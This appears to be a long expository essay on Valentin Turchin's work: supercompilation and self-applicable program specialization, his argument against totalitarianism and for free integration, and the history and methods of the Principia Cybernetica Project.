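Glück and Sørensen credit that early work with defining all three projections as metasystem transitions. Robert Glück and Klimov developed the idea in the project's *World Futures* issue. Glück and Klimov (1995), in *Metasystem transition schemes in computer science and mathematics*, used diagrams that place a program below the one that processes it. Turchin's 1993 notation expresses the same relation on one line, where S₂ ≻ S₁ means that S₂ examines and manipulates S₁. In this notation, the projections form a staircase:

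| Call | Levels, from the top | Still unknown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| spec(int, prog) | spec ≻ int | data | Translated program |
| spec(spec, int) | spec ≻ spec ≻ int | prog, data | Compiler |
| spec(spec, spec) | spec ≻ spec ≻ spec ≻ int | int, prog, data | Compiler generator |

Each row adds a copy of spec at the top and leaves one more thing unknown. The added copy can help because the specializer below it would otherwise repeat many of the same steps for every program it translated.

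The staircase fits the weak sense of control but not the strong one, since no program in the stack keeps anything steady against disturbances. It also differs from his biological examples, because a nervous system stays in the animal it controls, while a supercompiler is absent from the program it produces. The transition therefore occurs while someone is making the program, and the program that runs afterwards may have fewer levels of control than the original. In one of Mazeppa's examples, the original program contains an interpreter for a small mathematical language and an expression that multiplies two by three. The output is just the number six in that language, without the interpreter.

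### Working supercompilers

Turchin's group at City College in New York had a working supercompiler by the early 1980s. It could solve small problems as well as improve programs. Given a program that checked whether x satisfied the binary equation 11011110 + x = 100010100 (222 + x = 276 in decimal), it reduced the program to a test of whether x was 110110 (54).

For a larger test, Turchin described a simplified version of Fortran in about 70 lines of Refal and wrote a short factorial program in this simplified Fortran. The supercompiler examined 44 configurations as possible parts of the new program and kept ten. The result ran about 40 times faster than the interpreted original, and a test with Lisp gave a similar speedup. However, the comparison was with a slow interpreter, and an ordinary compiler would also have removed most of that overhead.

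Supercompiling the factorial program took almost two minutes on an IBM/370 mainframe. Turchin hoped to speed this up 10 to 20 times by compiling Refal properly, and about 40 times more by supercompiling the supercompiler. Together these would have cut the time to between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds. But in 1986 his supercompiler was too big and slow to process its own text. He compared the problem to that of early aircraft, in which a more powerful engine was also heavier.

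A group in Copenhagen led by Neil Jones achieved self-application first, with a simpler program. In 1985 they ran their partial evaluator, MIX, on its own text and obtained compilers and a compiler generator for small languages. MIX never generalized, and it handled only one function call at a time. A person also had to mark in advance which calls it should carry out and which it should leave in the new program. These marks made MIX small enough for self-application. Turchin admitted that his group had probably put too much emphasis on making everything automatic. Jones and his colleagues later found that a compiler made by self-application often translated a program about ten times faster than the partial evaluator did when run directly on the interpreter.

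Turchin and his collaborators succeeded in applying a supercompiler to itself in the mid-1990s. They limited it to a "flat" form of Refal, in which one function call cannot contain another. They also let it run any part of a calculation that had no unknowns directly, instead of simulating it step by step.

Later researchers built supercompilers for more widely used languages. According to *Profile of Valentin Turchin*, Turchin thought C++ was too closely tied to hardware details but considered Java a natural match when it appeared in the mid-1990s. He and Yuri Mostovoy founded Supercompilers, LLC, where Klimov and others developed the first version of JScp, a Java supercompiler, between 1999 and 2003. Klimov reports that it needed a lot of manual adjustment to give good results. The code it produced was surprisingly readable, but programmers had trouble tracing each piece back to the original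 code.

The results were better for Haskell, a language in which functions do not change stored data. Maximilian Bolingbroke added a supercompiler to the main Haskell compiler and improved running time on a set of test programs by an average of 42 per cent. The programs also allocated 34 per cent less memory. The speedup was much smaller than Turchin's factor of 40, but the starting point was code from a good modern compiler.

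Researchers have also used supercompilers to check that protocols are safe. In a computer with several processors, each may keep its own copy of the same memory, and a protocol has to prevent the copies from conflicting. Researchers can write a program that takes an unknown series of events, simulates the protocol, and returns "false" if it reaches a forbidden state. If the supercompiled version contains no way to return "false", the protocol is safe for every series of events. Andrei Nemytykh's SCP4, which continued Turchin's series of Refal supercompilers, verified protocols of this kind. *Finite Countermodel Based Verification for Program Transformation (A Case Study)* (2015) does the reverse and applies a verification method to program transformation.

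Recent work on improving programs mostly uses other methods. *Compiling by Proving* (2025) is fairly close to Turchin's approach, since it derives faster programs from a formal definition of a programming language. *SuperCoder* (2025) describes a language model trained to rewrite assembly code, the low-level instructions that compilers produce. The model's programs ran on average 1.46 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler at a high optimization setting. They passed 95.0 per cent of tests, whereas a correct supercompiler preserves the program's meaning by construction. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) classifies optimizers by how much work they do to analyse a program and to rewrite it. Conventional compilers limit both kinds of work so that programmers get quick results, which helps to explain why they have not adopted methods as computationally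 demanding as Turchin's.

### Limits on speed, size and time

Morten Sørensen proved in 1994 that positive supercompilation speeds up a program by at most a constant factor. The factor can differ from one program to another, but it does not grow with the size of the input, because the finished graph has a finite number of arrows and each replaces a limited number of the original steps. If no arrow replaces more than K steps, a run that used to take n steps still takes at least n/K.

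Suppose a simple sorting program takes n² steps to sort n items, and supercompilation makes it 40 times faster. For a million items, that cuts the work from 10¹² steps to 2.5 × 10¹⁰. A better sorting algorithm needs about n log₂ n steps, or 2 × 10⁷, over a thousand times fewer. Supercompilation also speeds up the search for AAB by only a constant factor. The simple program never makes more than three comparisons for each starting place, so its running time was already proportional to the length of the text.

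The bound applies to a particular method, and other methods can exceed it. Distillation, which Geoff Hamilton and his colleagues have developed since 2006, compares whole graphs instead of single configurations and can sometimes turn a slow algorithm into a fundamentally faster one.

A supercompiled program can also be much larger than the original, because driving makes a separate branch for each case. Mazeppa's documentation gives the example of a program that checks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. By default, the supercompiler tries to solve the formula in advance. The number of combinations grows from 2⁷ = 128 for seven variables to about 10¹⁵ for 50. The programmer can prevent this by marking two functions for separate treatment, but must first recognize the problem. *Optimizing Program Size Using Multi-result Supercompilation* (2020) describes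 another approach, in which the supercompiler produces several versions of the program and chooses a small one.

The test that guarantees that driving will end is also slow, because the supercompiler has to compare each new configuration with many earlier ones. On long calculations, these comparisons can take up most of the time. Mazeppa's documentation therefore advises against supercompiling a whole program at once, and attributes the method's limited use mainly to its unpredictability.

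Klimov gives a more basic reason for the failure to build what he calls a push-button "great optimizer". No single version of a program is the most optimized, because one may be faster, another smaller and a third easier to verify. The programmer knows which of these matters but often can't specify it. Klimov concludes that these tools should work interactively with people. The main commercial uses he lists, including Oracle's GraalVM, rely on the simpler method of partial evaluation, with guidance from programmers. GraalVM is nevertheless a success for Futamura's first idea, since it lets developers write an interpreter and get much of the speed of a compiler.

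### Why self-application did not keep paying

The sequence of projections ends after three steps. By definition, the compiler generator gives the same result for any interpreter as spec(spec, int). Since spec is also a program with two inputs, it can take the interpreter's place:

compiler generator(spec) = spec(spec, spec) = compiler generator

Given the specializer, the compiler generator only produces another copy of itself. A fourth step therefore adds nothing.

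Self-application also leaves the quality of the output unchanged. A supercompiler must preserve what a program computes, including when that program is a supercompiler. If the original takes 120 seconds to improve a program and a version produced by self-application takes 3, both still produce the same improved program. The faster version detects no redundancy that the slower one missed, so it has no better method to use on its own text the next time.

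The first round removes most of the waste that the method can detect, though further rounds might bring a small speedup. These gains cannot multiply forever, because a program still has to read its input and write its output.

Turchin knew that supercompilation alone was not powerful enough, and his 1993 paper proposed a way around the problem. He placed an interpreter between the supercompiler and the program:

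Scp ≻ Int ≻ F

Here Scp is the supercompiler and F is the program to improve. The interpreter, Int, works on descriptions of all the possible runs of F, and can examine a run from its end as well as its beginning. Adding it allowed the method to merge the two passes in the program with the growing string of B's, which direct supercompilation had failed to do. Turchin suggested that stacking further interpreters might increase the method's power again, which was the stairway effect he considered the essence of evolution.

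Turchin's example shows that another level can make a transformer more capable, but he worked it out by hand because he had not yet connected his supercompiler to such an interpreter. The improvement also came from a new idea, reading runs in both directions, which he had put into the interpreter himself. Adding a second copy of the same interpreter would not supply another idea, so his staircase could repeat a step automatically but could not produce a different one.

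According to Klimov, Turchin's theory led him to expect a burst of work on program analysis and transformation, just as cells multiply once something controls them. Klimov believes this transition is now under way and has accelerated since about 2012. Automatic verification and program generation have grown, but many of the successful methods, such as modern solvers for logical formulas, owe little to self-application.

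These limits do not apply to a program that can change what it computes. *SuperCoder* used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, and the model then wrote programs that were faster and more often correct. A supercompiler that processes its own text cannot improve in this way, because the program it produces must behave exactly as the original does.

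## Totalitarianism as a false form of human integration

Turchin's case against totalitarianism starts from his idea of creativity. In the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, he wrote that nothing produced within an existing system of control is creative, whether it comes from a computer or from someone writing stereotyped articles. A creative act goes outside the system, and he equated it with a metasystem transition. Rulers who forbid people to question the system of control also forbid them to create, and Turchin believed that a society without creativity could not develop.

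### Integration and freedom

Turchin saw a contradiction between drawing people into an ever larger whole and leaving them free and creative. Modern states increasingly shape their citizens' needs, tastes and opinions, and people feel that they are turning into standard parts of a machine. His argument for a way out has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have to integrate further, because otherwise culture cannot develop and human power over nature cannot grow.
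2. Individual creativity now drives evolution, as genetic variation did before human beings appeared.
3. Totalitarian rulers unite people by smoothing out their differences. This destroys creativity, so a totalitarian society must decay.
4. Pure individualism cannot hold a society together, and it eventually provokes totalitarianism.
5. People should therefore integrate consciously, in a way that preserves and develops their creative freedom.

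The first premise is plausible if it means only that people need some integration, since nobody could build modern science alone. Turchin's argument depends on the stronger claim that people always need more integration, but he gives little evidence for it. Scientists in rival countries have often made good progress without a common government.

Turchin defended the fourth premise by arguing that individualists treat society as a means of peaceful coexistence and private benefit, a view that gives life no higher meaning. Traditional religions had supplied that meaning, although they opposed individualism in principle and tolerated it only as a weakness. He thought that as religion declined, individualism would spread unchecked until people turned to totalitarian movements in protest.

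This premise has little historical support. Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1933 were not especially individualistic countries, and war and economic crisis had shaken both. The Netherlands and Denmark are now among the most individualistic and least religious countries in the world, and neither has moved towards totalitarianism. The philosopher Hannah Arendt had argued more defensibly in 1951 that totalitarian movements recruit isolated people, but people who value personal independence are not necessarily isolated.

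### The totalitarian person

In Turchin's description, a totalitarian state has a hierarchy of officials, usually with one person or a small group at the top. It also has an official ideology, which every citizen must adopt as a personal worldview. Citizens get only as much freedom as they need to carry out orders.

People who adapt to this life acquire prohibitions they cannot break. A curious scientist loses his curiosity about certain subjects. A man who would die for his country trembles before its leader. Another thinks of himself as honest and says what he knows to be a lie, without connecting the two. Such people can steal or kill because "it is necessary", without ever asking whether it is.

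Turchin held that members of early societies followed social norms much as animals follow instincts, and that critical thinking began when people started to examine those norms. The totalitarian person can no longer think critically in some areas but may still do so in others, so he can be a good physicist.

In return, he gets a feeling of belonging to a great whole. Turchin took this feeling seriously. He thought people have an inner need for integration, and that totalitarianism is strong because it partly satisfies that need. Someone who sees through totalitarianism may come to reject every kind of unity and comradeship, but is usually too frightened to say so. He then cares only about himself and submits to everything. Turchin argued that totalitarianism and individualism produce each other.

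### Reform and the ideal society

Turchin divided *The Inertia of Fear* into three parts, on totalitarianism, on socialism and on the choice between them. In the first, which draws on his own life, he argues that Soviet totalitarianism "ends up in a static regime", as A Chronicle of Current Events reported in 1975. He also criticizes historical materialism, the official Marxist theory that economic conditions determine the course of history. He wanted critics of the state to show its rulers a way out of the dead end, rather than set themselves up as the state's enemies.

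Turchin's practical demands were moderate. In a 1970 open letter, he, Sakharov and Medvedev asked the Soviet leaders to free political prisoners, stop jamming foreign radio stations and gradually introduce elections with more than one candidate. They argued that restrictions on information were holding the country back, above all in computing.

Turchin's long-term hopes were much more radical. *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin* (Joslyn, 1986) quotes his definition of socialism as "a religion which proclaims the integration of mankind as its supreme goal". Turchin used "religion" to mean a person's highest desires, with or without belief in the supernatural. Someone who wants to do well at work can keep asking why until he reaches a goal for which he has no further reason. Science can rule out some of these final goals as inconsistent with the facts.

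Turchin's ideal society depends on a distinction between two kinds of relationship. People have "m-bonds" with those they merely know of, such as celebrities, and "v-bonds" with family, friends and close colleagues. V-bonds take a long time to form, and Turchin thought nobody could maintain as many as a hundred. Representative governments rely on m-bonds, because most voters know their leaders only through the media.

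Turchin wanted to build government from v-bonds instead. People would form groups of perhaps ten, in which everyone knew everyone else well. Each group would choose one member by consensus to join a group at the next level, and so on up to a single group for the whole world. Members of any group could recall a representative from any higher level. For a population N and groups of size v, Joslyn calculated the number of levels as

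d = log N / log v

With five billion people in groups of ten, d is about 9.7. Someone active at every level needs nine close relationships at each, so the president of the world would need about 87, which is uncomfortably close to Turchin's limit.

Consensus is essential. If groups settled for a majority of six in ten, a leader could win in a system with ten levels with the support of only 0.6¹⁰ of the population, or about 0.6 per cent. Russia had also tried a similar system of councils. Under the constitution of 1918, local councils, or soviets, sent delegates to higher councils, and voters had the right to recall them. The Communist Party soon controlled the councils at every level. Turchin could have answered that the soviets were not built on close friendships, but a right of recall does little for people who are afraid to use it, so the modest demands of 1970 would have had to come first.

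Soviet citizens could read the book only illegally, but they could try to listen to it on Radio Liberty, an American-funded station in Munich. An announcer read it in Russian for the series *Unpublished Works of Soviet Authors* (1977). The tenth instalment, recorded that December, was on totalitarianism and economics.

### Cells and citizens

Turchin based his hope that people could integrate and remain free largely on a comparison with the body. When cells joined into many-celled organisms, he wrote, they kept their biological functions of exchanging matter and reproducing by division, and the life of the organism arises through these functions. For Turchin, creative free will is the "biological" function of a person, so an integrated society should preserve it too.

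In the foreword to *The Phenomenon of Science*, Graham quotes Turchin's warning that likening society to an organism can serve a fascist-type state. According to *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Marxists dislike the comparison's emphasis on cooperation because they see society as a conflict between oppressors and oppressed, while supporters of free markets reject its picture of individuals as little cells subordinated to a collective.

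The analogy fails for one of the two functions that Turchin named. A free-living cell divides when it has enough food, but a cell in an animal's body normally divides only when it receives the right signals from other cells. Most nerve cells never divide again, and human red blood cells lose their nuclei, and with them their genes, before they enter the bloodstream.

The body also controls whether its cells survive. Many self-destruct if they stop receiving survival signals from their neighbours, and immune cells kill some of those that turn cancerous. Evolution could produce this arrangement because a body's cells are almost genetically identical, unlike the citizens of a state. A state that treated its citizens this way would be far more oppressive than the Soviet Union.

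Comparing people to cells is even less helpful on creativity. Turchin wanted the integrated society to preserve acts that nobody could have predicted, but a body cell that behaves in a new way is usually damaged. Taken literally, the analogy suggests treating dissidents as diseased, as the Soviet authorities did in 1970 when they confined the biologist Zhores Medvedev, the twin brother of Turchin's co-author Roy, in a psychiatric hospital.

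Turchin's best reply would be to drop the comparison with cell division and keep the one with the exchange of matter. A body dies if its cells stop taking in nutrients and releasing energy, so the whole depends on something that only the parts can do. A developing society depends on its members' creativity in the same way. He could add that the body does use novelty in its immune system. During an infection, some immune cells mutate their antibody genes at a high rate, and those whose antibodies bind best to the pathogen multiply.

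This reply is good enough for the 1977 book, where Turchin used the analogy to ask why integration and freedom should be incompatible and admitted that human beings might be unsuitable material for integration. He and Joslyn were more confident in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989), where they wrote that evolution had already "successfully solved" the same contradiction at other levels.

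Even so, the reply gives rulers a reason to protect only the creativity they can use. Under Stalin, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev worked as prisoners in special laboratories and still produced valuable designs. To defend the freedom of people whose ideas are useless or unwelcome to the state, Turchin needs to value freedom for its own sake. The manifesto calls it "the essence of life", but that is a moral commitment that the history of cells cannot establish.

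### Goguen's objection

Turchin and Joslyn made the manifesto public in the autumn of 1989 by posting it, with a proposal for their project, on CYBSYS-L, a mailing list for researchers in cybernetics and systems theory. A heated debate followed. In Heylighen's (1991) *Workbook of the 1st Principia Cybernetica Workshop*, Joslyn dates it to the winter of 1990.

The most outspoken critic was Joseph Goguen, an American computer scientist. According to Heylighen and Joslyn's *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica* (1993), published on Principia Cybernetica Web, Goguen took words such as "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous, totalitarian ideology and objected to the project's search for consensus. Joslyn and Turchin replied that human freedom was essential to their philosophy and that readers should take the words mainly in their abstract, technical sense. In their view,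 a metasystem transition increases the freedom of the system.

Turchin and Joslyn did not want a totalitarian state. Turchin had lost his job for defending Sakharov, and "The Cybernetic Manifesto" calls totalitarianism an evolutionary dead end. It also states that people can integrate into super-beings only by free choice.

The reply gives the theory less support. Control in Turchin's technical sense limits freedom, as a dictator does, and a whole can become freer while its parts become less free. For example, a government that conscripts a million men can do things it could not do before, but each conscript can do less.

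Some passages in the manifesto are also troubling, whatever "control" means. The manifesto predicts a world government. It also predicts that only a small part of humanity will merge into super-beings, and that this part will ultimately control the Universe. It calls everyone else "human plankton". Joining would be voluntary, but those who stayed out would apparently have no say over the beings in charge. Turchin's earlier call for scientific control of society raises the same concern.

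Turchin had a better answer in *The Inertia of Fear*, where people choose their representatives and can remove them. The manifesto provides no such right, and the definition of a metasystem transition does not distinguish a union whose members can dismiss the controller from one whose members cannot. Goguen misjudged the manifesto's intent, but he was right to worry about a theory that praises integration without making this distinction.

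Heylighen returned to the subject in *The superorganism* (2000), published on Principia Cybernetica Web, arguing that the Soviet economy was a poor example of a cybernetic system because it lacked feedback. Planners issued orders with little regard for their effects and could not work out how many left shoes the population needed.

He also appealed to the law of requisite variety, formulated by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It concerns how many different responses a controller needs to cope with the disturbances it faces. In Ashby's simplest case, any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. If there are nine disturbances and only three possible responses, the controller cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 9/3 = 3. It needs nine responses to get the same outcome every time. Heylighen concluded that a society copes best if its members develop freely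 and make many decisions for themselves. He noted that even ant colonies find food more efficiently if some ants regularly leave the established paths.

These are good arguments against rigid central planning, but they do not show that well-informed rulers would have to allow political freedom. Feedback helps a controller reach its goal, whatever that goal is. KGB informers gave Soviet leaders feedback about dissent, which officers used to find people like Turchin. Rulers can also let engineers and managers try many methods while forbidding anyone to question the purpose of the work.

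Heylighen also relied on what he saw as a continuing trend towards freedom and democracy, and *The Global Superorganism* describes hierarchies in decline. The political trend has since reversed. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, reported a worldwide decline in freedom every year from 2006 to 2024.

### Decay and survival

Dissidents disagreed about how long the Soviet system could last. The issue of the Chronicle that summarized Turchin's book in 1975 also reported the opposite forecast by Yury Orlov, another dissident physicist, who expected totalitarianism to spread across the world on a socialist basis. The writer Vladimir Bukovsky recalls in the Bukovsky Archive's *“Too Few”?* that he had no doubt the system would collapse and expected this towards the end of the century. He and his friends argued about Andrei Amalrik's essay "Will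 the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?"

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 21 years after Turchin wrote that totalitarianism was "doomed to rot and decay". The country had fallen far behind in computing, as he and his co-authors had warned in 1970, and few people still believed the official ideology. The timing fits his explanation less well, because the economy grew quickly under Stalin, when repression was at its worst, and slowed in the milder decades that followed. The state fell apart only after Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship and reduced people's fear.

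Turchin could reply that the damage takes time to appear. A poor country can grow for decades by moving peasants into factories and copying foreign machines, but it needs much more creativity once it has caught up. Many economists explain the Soviet slowdown roughly this way.

Other cases support Turchin's argument less well. Foreign armies, rather than internal decay, destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945 and the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia in 1979. Three generations of one family have ruled North Korea since 1948. Their government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and later built nuclear weapons. The Communist Party has now governed China for longer than the Soviet party governed Russia. China's economy grew much faster after 1978, when the party gave people more economic freedom, which supports Turchin's view of individual initiative. But the party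 kept its monopoly of political power, and China now publishes more scientific papers than any other country. Scholars disagree about whether to call the present system totalitarian.

Turchin did not say when decay should appear or how to measure it, so even North Korea does not strictly refute him. He also predicted both stasis and decay, although a static regime need not decay. In the same chapter of the 1977 book, he called ant society "absolutely stable", and ants have lived in colonies for more than 100 million years. He also worried that people might become trapped in a perfectly stable and happy society like those in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley. These passages contradict the manifesto's claim that everything that does not develop perishes.

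The fall of a totalitarian state does not necessarily lead to free integration either. Russia.Post's *recurrent totalitarianism* argues that Soviet institutions and everyday habits continued to reproduce themselves after 1991. Russia's reformers almost immediately rejected barring former officials from power, and an attempt to put the Communist Party on trial failed. This fits Turchin's portrait of the totalitarian person well, since people do not lose their inner prohibitions as soon as a government falls.

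Soviet leaders accepted reform partly because they could see freer countries overtaking them. A stagnant world government would have no such rivals and could last as long as it controlled its population. Turchin expected integration to produce a world government, so his argument from decay is weakest for the future he predicted.

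## How the Principia Cybernetica Project worked

Turchin wanted people to combine their efforts without giving up their creative freedom, and from 1989 he tried to produce a philosophy this way. He and his fellow editors of the Principia Cybernetica Project invited researchers around the world to write short, linked texts and use computer networks to work towards agreement.

### From mailing list to website

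Turchin already had the idea of a philosophical system with many authors when he met Joslyn in 1987. Joslyn was a software engineer and systems theorist who had reviewed Turchin's books the year before. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*, he suggested building the system with email, electronic publishing and hypertext, in which readers follow links from one text to another. The two founded the project and became its first editors.

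Joslyn and Turchin announced the project on the CYBSYS-L mailing list in *First public introduction of the Principia Cybernetica Project* (1989). The message is dated 23 December, although the project's history places the announcement in the autumn of that year. Heylighen replied within two weeks in *Comments on the Principia Cybernetica Project* (1990), writing that he completely agreed with the philosophy of "The Cybernetic Manifesto". He had been thinking of a similar network of researchers himself, and that spring he became the third editor.

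In July 1991 the editors held a five-day workshop in Brussels. The workbook that Heylighen edited for it lists 16 contributors from eight countries. That year the project also opened its own mailing list, which grew to more than 100 participants.

The editors had expected to write their own hypertext system or wait for a commercial one. Then the World Wide Web appeared, and in July 1993 they set up a web server at the Free University of Brussels. By the project's own account, it was the first in Belgium. Daily requests rose from a few dozen to about 8,000 by 1998. A Belgian research grant paid for a full-time assistant, Johan Bollen, from January 1994.

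The 1995 special issue of *World Futures*, "The Quantum of Evolution", was the first extensive account of the project's theory. The editors invited outsiders such as Powers and Campbell to contribute, hoping to resolve gaps and inconsistencies. In their introduction to the issue on the project's website, Heylighen and Joslyn admitted there was still no consensus on many of its topics. On his university page, Heylighen describes the project as "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death.

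### A philosophy made of nodes

The project's name refers to *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell used mathematical methods to study the foundations of mathematics. Heylighen (2000) explained in *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View* that the editors wanted to do the same for cybernetics. Cyberneticians hoped to unify the sciences but had not unified their own field. Donald McNeil, a systems theorist at the 1991 workshop, complained that after more than fifty years most of them could not even agree on a definition of "system".

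The basic unit of the philosophy was a node, which could be a definition, an essay, a picture or a whole book. Nearly every node had one parent above it, so readers could work down from general topics to specific ones, and links across the hierarchy connected related ideas. The 1989 announcement provided for three kinds of node:

- **Consensus nodes** held ideas that the contributors and editors shared.
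- **Individual contributions** developed those ideas in a similar spirit, but not everyone had to agree with them.
- **Discussion nodes** held criticism, defence and other ideas. On the website, any reader could add one as a comment, without an editor's approval.

Joslyn wanted the nodes to form a semantic network, in which each link has a type that specifies how two concepts are related. Suppose one link records that a thermostat *is a kind of* control system, and another that a control system *contains* a sensor. A program could then infer that a thermostat contains a sensor, which ordinary web links would not allow. The editors did not expect to capture all meaning this way. Joslyn and Heylighen wrote on Principia Cybernetica Web that a node's meaning depends partly on its links and partly on how the reader interprets the text.

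They also applied their theory of evolution to the text. Rewriting a node counts as a mutation and changing its links as a recombination, and editors or programs then select the versions worth keeping. Heylighen thought ECHO, a program by the philosopher Paul Thagard, might help. Users enter which statements support or contradict each other, and the program calculates which of several competing theories fits together best. By 2000 the project had not put this into practice, though Bollen and Heylighen had experimented with links that adapt to readers' behaviour.

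In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Collaborative Knowledge Development*, Heylighen and Joslyn even expected metasystem transitions to occur within the website. In practice, three editors mostly accepted, rejected and revised texts, as journal editors do. The comparison with natural selection adds little, especially as the editors also wrote most of the main nodes.

### Progressive formalization

Anyone who tries to define every term in a philosophy soon ends up with circular definitions. Turchin addressed this problem with a method he called progressive formalization, which he explained in *Epistemology* with the example of a ruler. Physicists begin by measuring distances with rulers. Later they study the structure of matter and find that a ruler is itself made of atoms. The concepts of a ruler and an atom therefore come to depend on each other.

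Turchin's solution was to keep both concepts of a ruler. If A < B means that B relies on A, the concepts form a chain:

A < B < A′ < B′

Here A is the everyday ruler, a marked stick that anyone can learn to use. B is a theory of atoms that relies on measurements made with such sticks, and A′ is the ruler described as a structure of atoms. Turchin's example stops there, but B′ could be a more accurate theory of atoms, based on measurements that allow for how a ruler expands when warm. A stays in the system because a reader who does not understand B′ can work back through A′ and B to the stick.

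The sceptic in the dialogue objects that Turchin defines his basic concepts through modelling, which itself relies on those concepts. Turchin accepts this and says a reader may start anywhere in the chain. Turchin prefers to start with modelling because he can check whether someone uses that idea correctly. When the sceptic then asks what a cybernetic system is, Turchin declines to define it, saying that any notion the sceptic already has will do for now.

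It is a reasonable way to begin, and most people learn a science like this. But Turchin wrote in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Progressive formalization* that the chain should end in intuitions nobody disagrees about. That works for rulers but not for "control", which Turchin's readers understood differently from the start and which he and Joslyn went on to define in different ways. Physicists can also check that the atomic description still fits the stick they began with, but it is much less clear how anyone would check that a formal definition of freedom still describes what people meant by the word.

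### Actions and predictions

The editors based their philosophy on actions instead of material objects. Heylighen's examples of an elementary action are the decay of a radioactive particle and the joining of two atoms into a molecule. A process is a sequence of such actions. Processes combine things at random. The stable combinations last and over time build up into atoms, organisms and societies.

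Turchin took his argument for this view partly from Arthur Schopenhauer, the German philosopher who described the world as will and representation. Turchin held that our picture of objects in space and time is only a picture, whereas an action is "an irrefutable reality". His outline for the 1991 workshop arranged the whole philosophy under one formula:

our knowledge + our will = our future

Knowledge gives a person options, but choosing one takes an act of will. A railway timetable, for example, shows a traveller where she can go, not where she wants to go. Turchin accordingly defined an action as the result of a free choice, and the state of the world as the set of actions open to each will.

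These definitions fit a traveller much better than a radioactive atom. Heylighen wrote that every action can be "assigned to, or labelled by, an agent", which would make the atom the agent of its own decay. The editors gave no evidence that the atom really chooses, and if "agent" is only a label, the claim adds nothing to what physicists already say about decay.

Heylighen also thought the philosophy could explain why there is something rather than nothing. In his view, any variation, such as a quantum fluctuation in a vacuum, would be enough to start the evolution of a universe. But a vacuum that can fluctuate already has physical properties, so this would explain only how a universe might come from something that already existed.

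The theory of knowledge is more precise. Turchin defined a piece of knowledge as a generator of predictions or of other pieces of knowledge. For example, nobody can test the equation x + y = y + x directly, but it generates 7 + 4 = 4 + 7. That equation is still abstract, but it generates the prediction that seven apples and four apples make the same total in either order.

Turchin defined a prediction as a statement that some process will reach a specified end. For example, someone told that the distance from Boston to Portland is 107 miles can predict that an odometer set to zero in Boston will read 107 in Portland. Turchin considered a statement true if the predictions people make from it come true, and meaningless if nobody can see how it could lead to a prediction. Even "Mary had a little lamb" is meaningful in his view, because it adds to the listener's picture of the world, which people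 use to make predictions.

Turchin left a large gap in his definition of knowledge. No general method can determine in advance whether a generator will ever produce a prediction, so he allowed for "empty knowledge", which never produces one. A doctrine that generates only more doctrine could therefore count as knowledge indefinitely.

The project's own metaphysics is at risk of being empty in this sense. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a claim about what the world is really like is a proposal to build a model along those lines, so the claim that actions are fundamental depends on what people can build with it. Heylighen used elementary processes to reconstruct the structure of space and time, and Turchin proposed new foundations for set theory, but neither attempt seems to have given physicists a new prediction to test.

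### The dispute over consensus

Goguen, who had attacked the manifesto's political language, also objected to the search for consensus. He argued that all opinions are valuable and that nobody should privilege one over the others. Other critics, mostly postmodernists and social constructivists, added that a variety of opinions is a source of creativity.

Heylighen and Joslyn replied on Principia Cybernetica Web that different opinions produce new ideas only when people confront them with one another, and that people who don't try to agree will keep the views they have. The editors did not intend to impose a consensus or expect to reach a complete one in the foreseeable future, but they thought that a discipline, or a society, needs broad agreement on its basic concepts to advance. Critics could always add discussion nodes. Gordon Pask, a British cyberneticist and a leading social constructivist,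 welcomed the project enthusiastically, so the dispute did not divide people neatly by school of thought.

Joslyn and Turchin had also planned for disagreements that nobody could resolve. If one contributor asserted P and another asserted not-P, the project could record "P or not P" as a "null consensus". In ordinary logic that statement is true whatever P is, so it contains no information. Their example, that some writers describe information as high entropy and others as low entropy, was more useful because an editor can at least record the conditions under which each usage arises.

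The editors' reply is convincing about discussion but leaves open who decides when there is agreement. In 1989 a consensus node was to contain ideas shared by the contributors and the editors. By 2000 Heylighen defined it as a node on which all the editors agreed, and there were still only three of them. Critics could publish freely, but only in comments attached to the main text. Goguen was therefore right that the arrangement privileged one view, although any edited work does this, and the editors were open about their role.

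When Heylighen presented the project in Vienna in April 1990, Rod Swenson, who was generally sympathetic, asked how anyone could maintain copyright in a network written by many people. The editors partly addressed this by putting authors' names and a date on each node. Academic credit was harder to provide. Heylighen later wrote that specialists had little incentive to contribute, because a node did not count as a journal publication.

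### Results

In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Progress Report* (1994), Heylighen and Joslyn scored the project against its 13 original aims, giving one point for each aim achieved and half a point for each partial success. The total was 9 out of 13, or 69 per cent. This score is too generous. Several of the points were for things the web made possible for everyone, such as reading texts in various orders. Two of the three aims they marked "mostly no", expressing the semantic relations between terms and unifying terminology across disciplines, were much closer to the project's purpose.

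The semantic network never got beyond a small experiment. Heylighen partly blamed the commercial web, whose developers cared more about appearance than about typed links. He also conceded that the editors had probably underestimated how hard it is to organize knowledge in this way.

Few people wrote for the project. Heylighen and Turchin's *List of contributors*, begun in 1991 and last updated in 1998, has 21 names, including the three editors and Bollen, though they said it was incomplete. In 2000 the website had about 2,000 documents, of which about 500 were nodes the editors had selected and about 500 were readers' comments. Heylighen acknowledged that outsiders had written fewer of the main nodes than he had hoped. Specialists kept to their own topics, while many of the people who wanted a complete world view were amateurs with unusable theories of their own, a problem he called the "crackpot"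 factor. The comments also varied in quality. Principia Cybernetica Web's *User Annotations* for September 2002 includes corrections to an article on Gödel's theorem and an insult posted under the project's own name.

Wikipedia, which began in 2001, attracted far more authors to a similar network of linked pages. It let anyone edit the main text, and its contributors did not need to share a philosophy.

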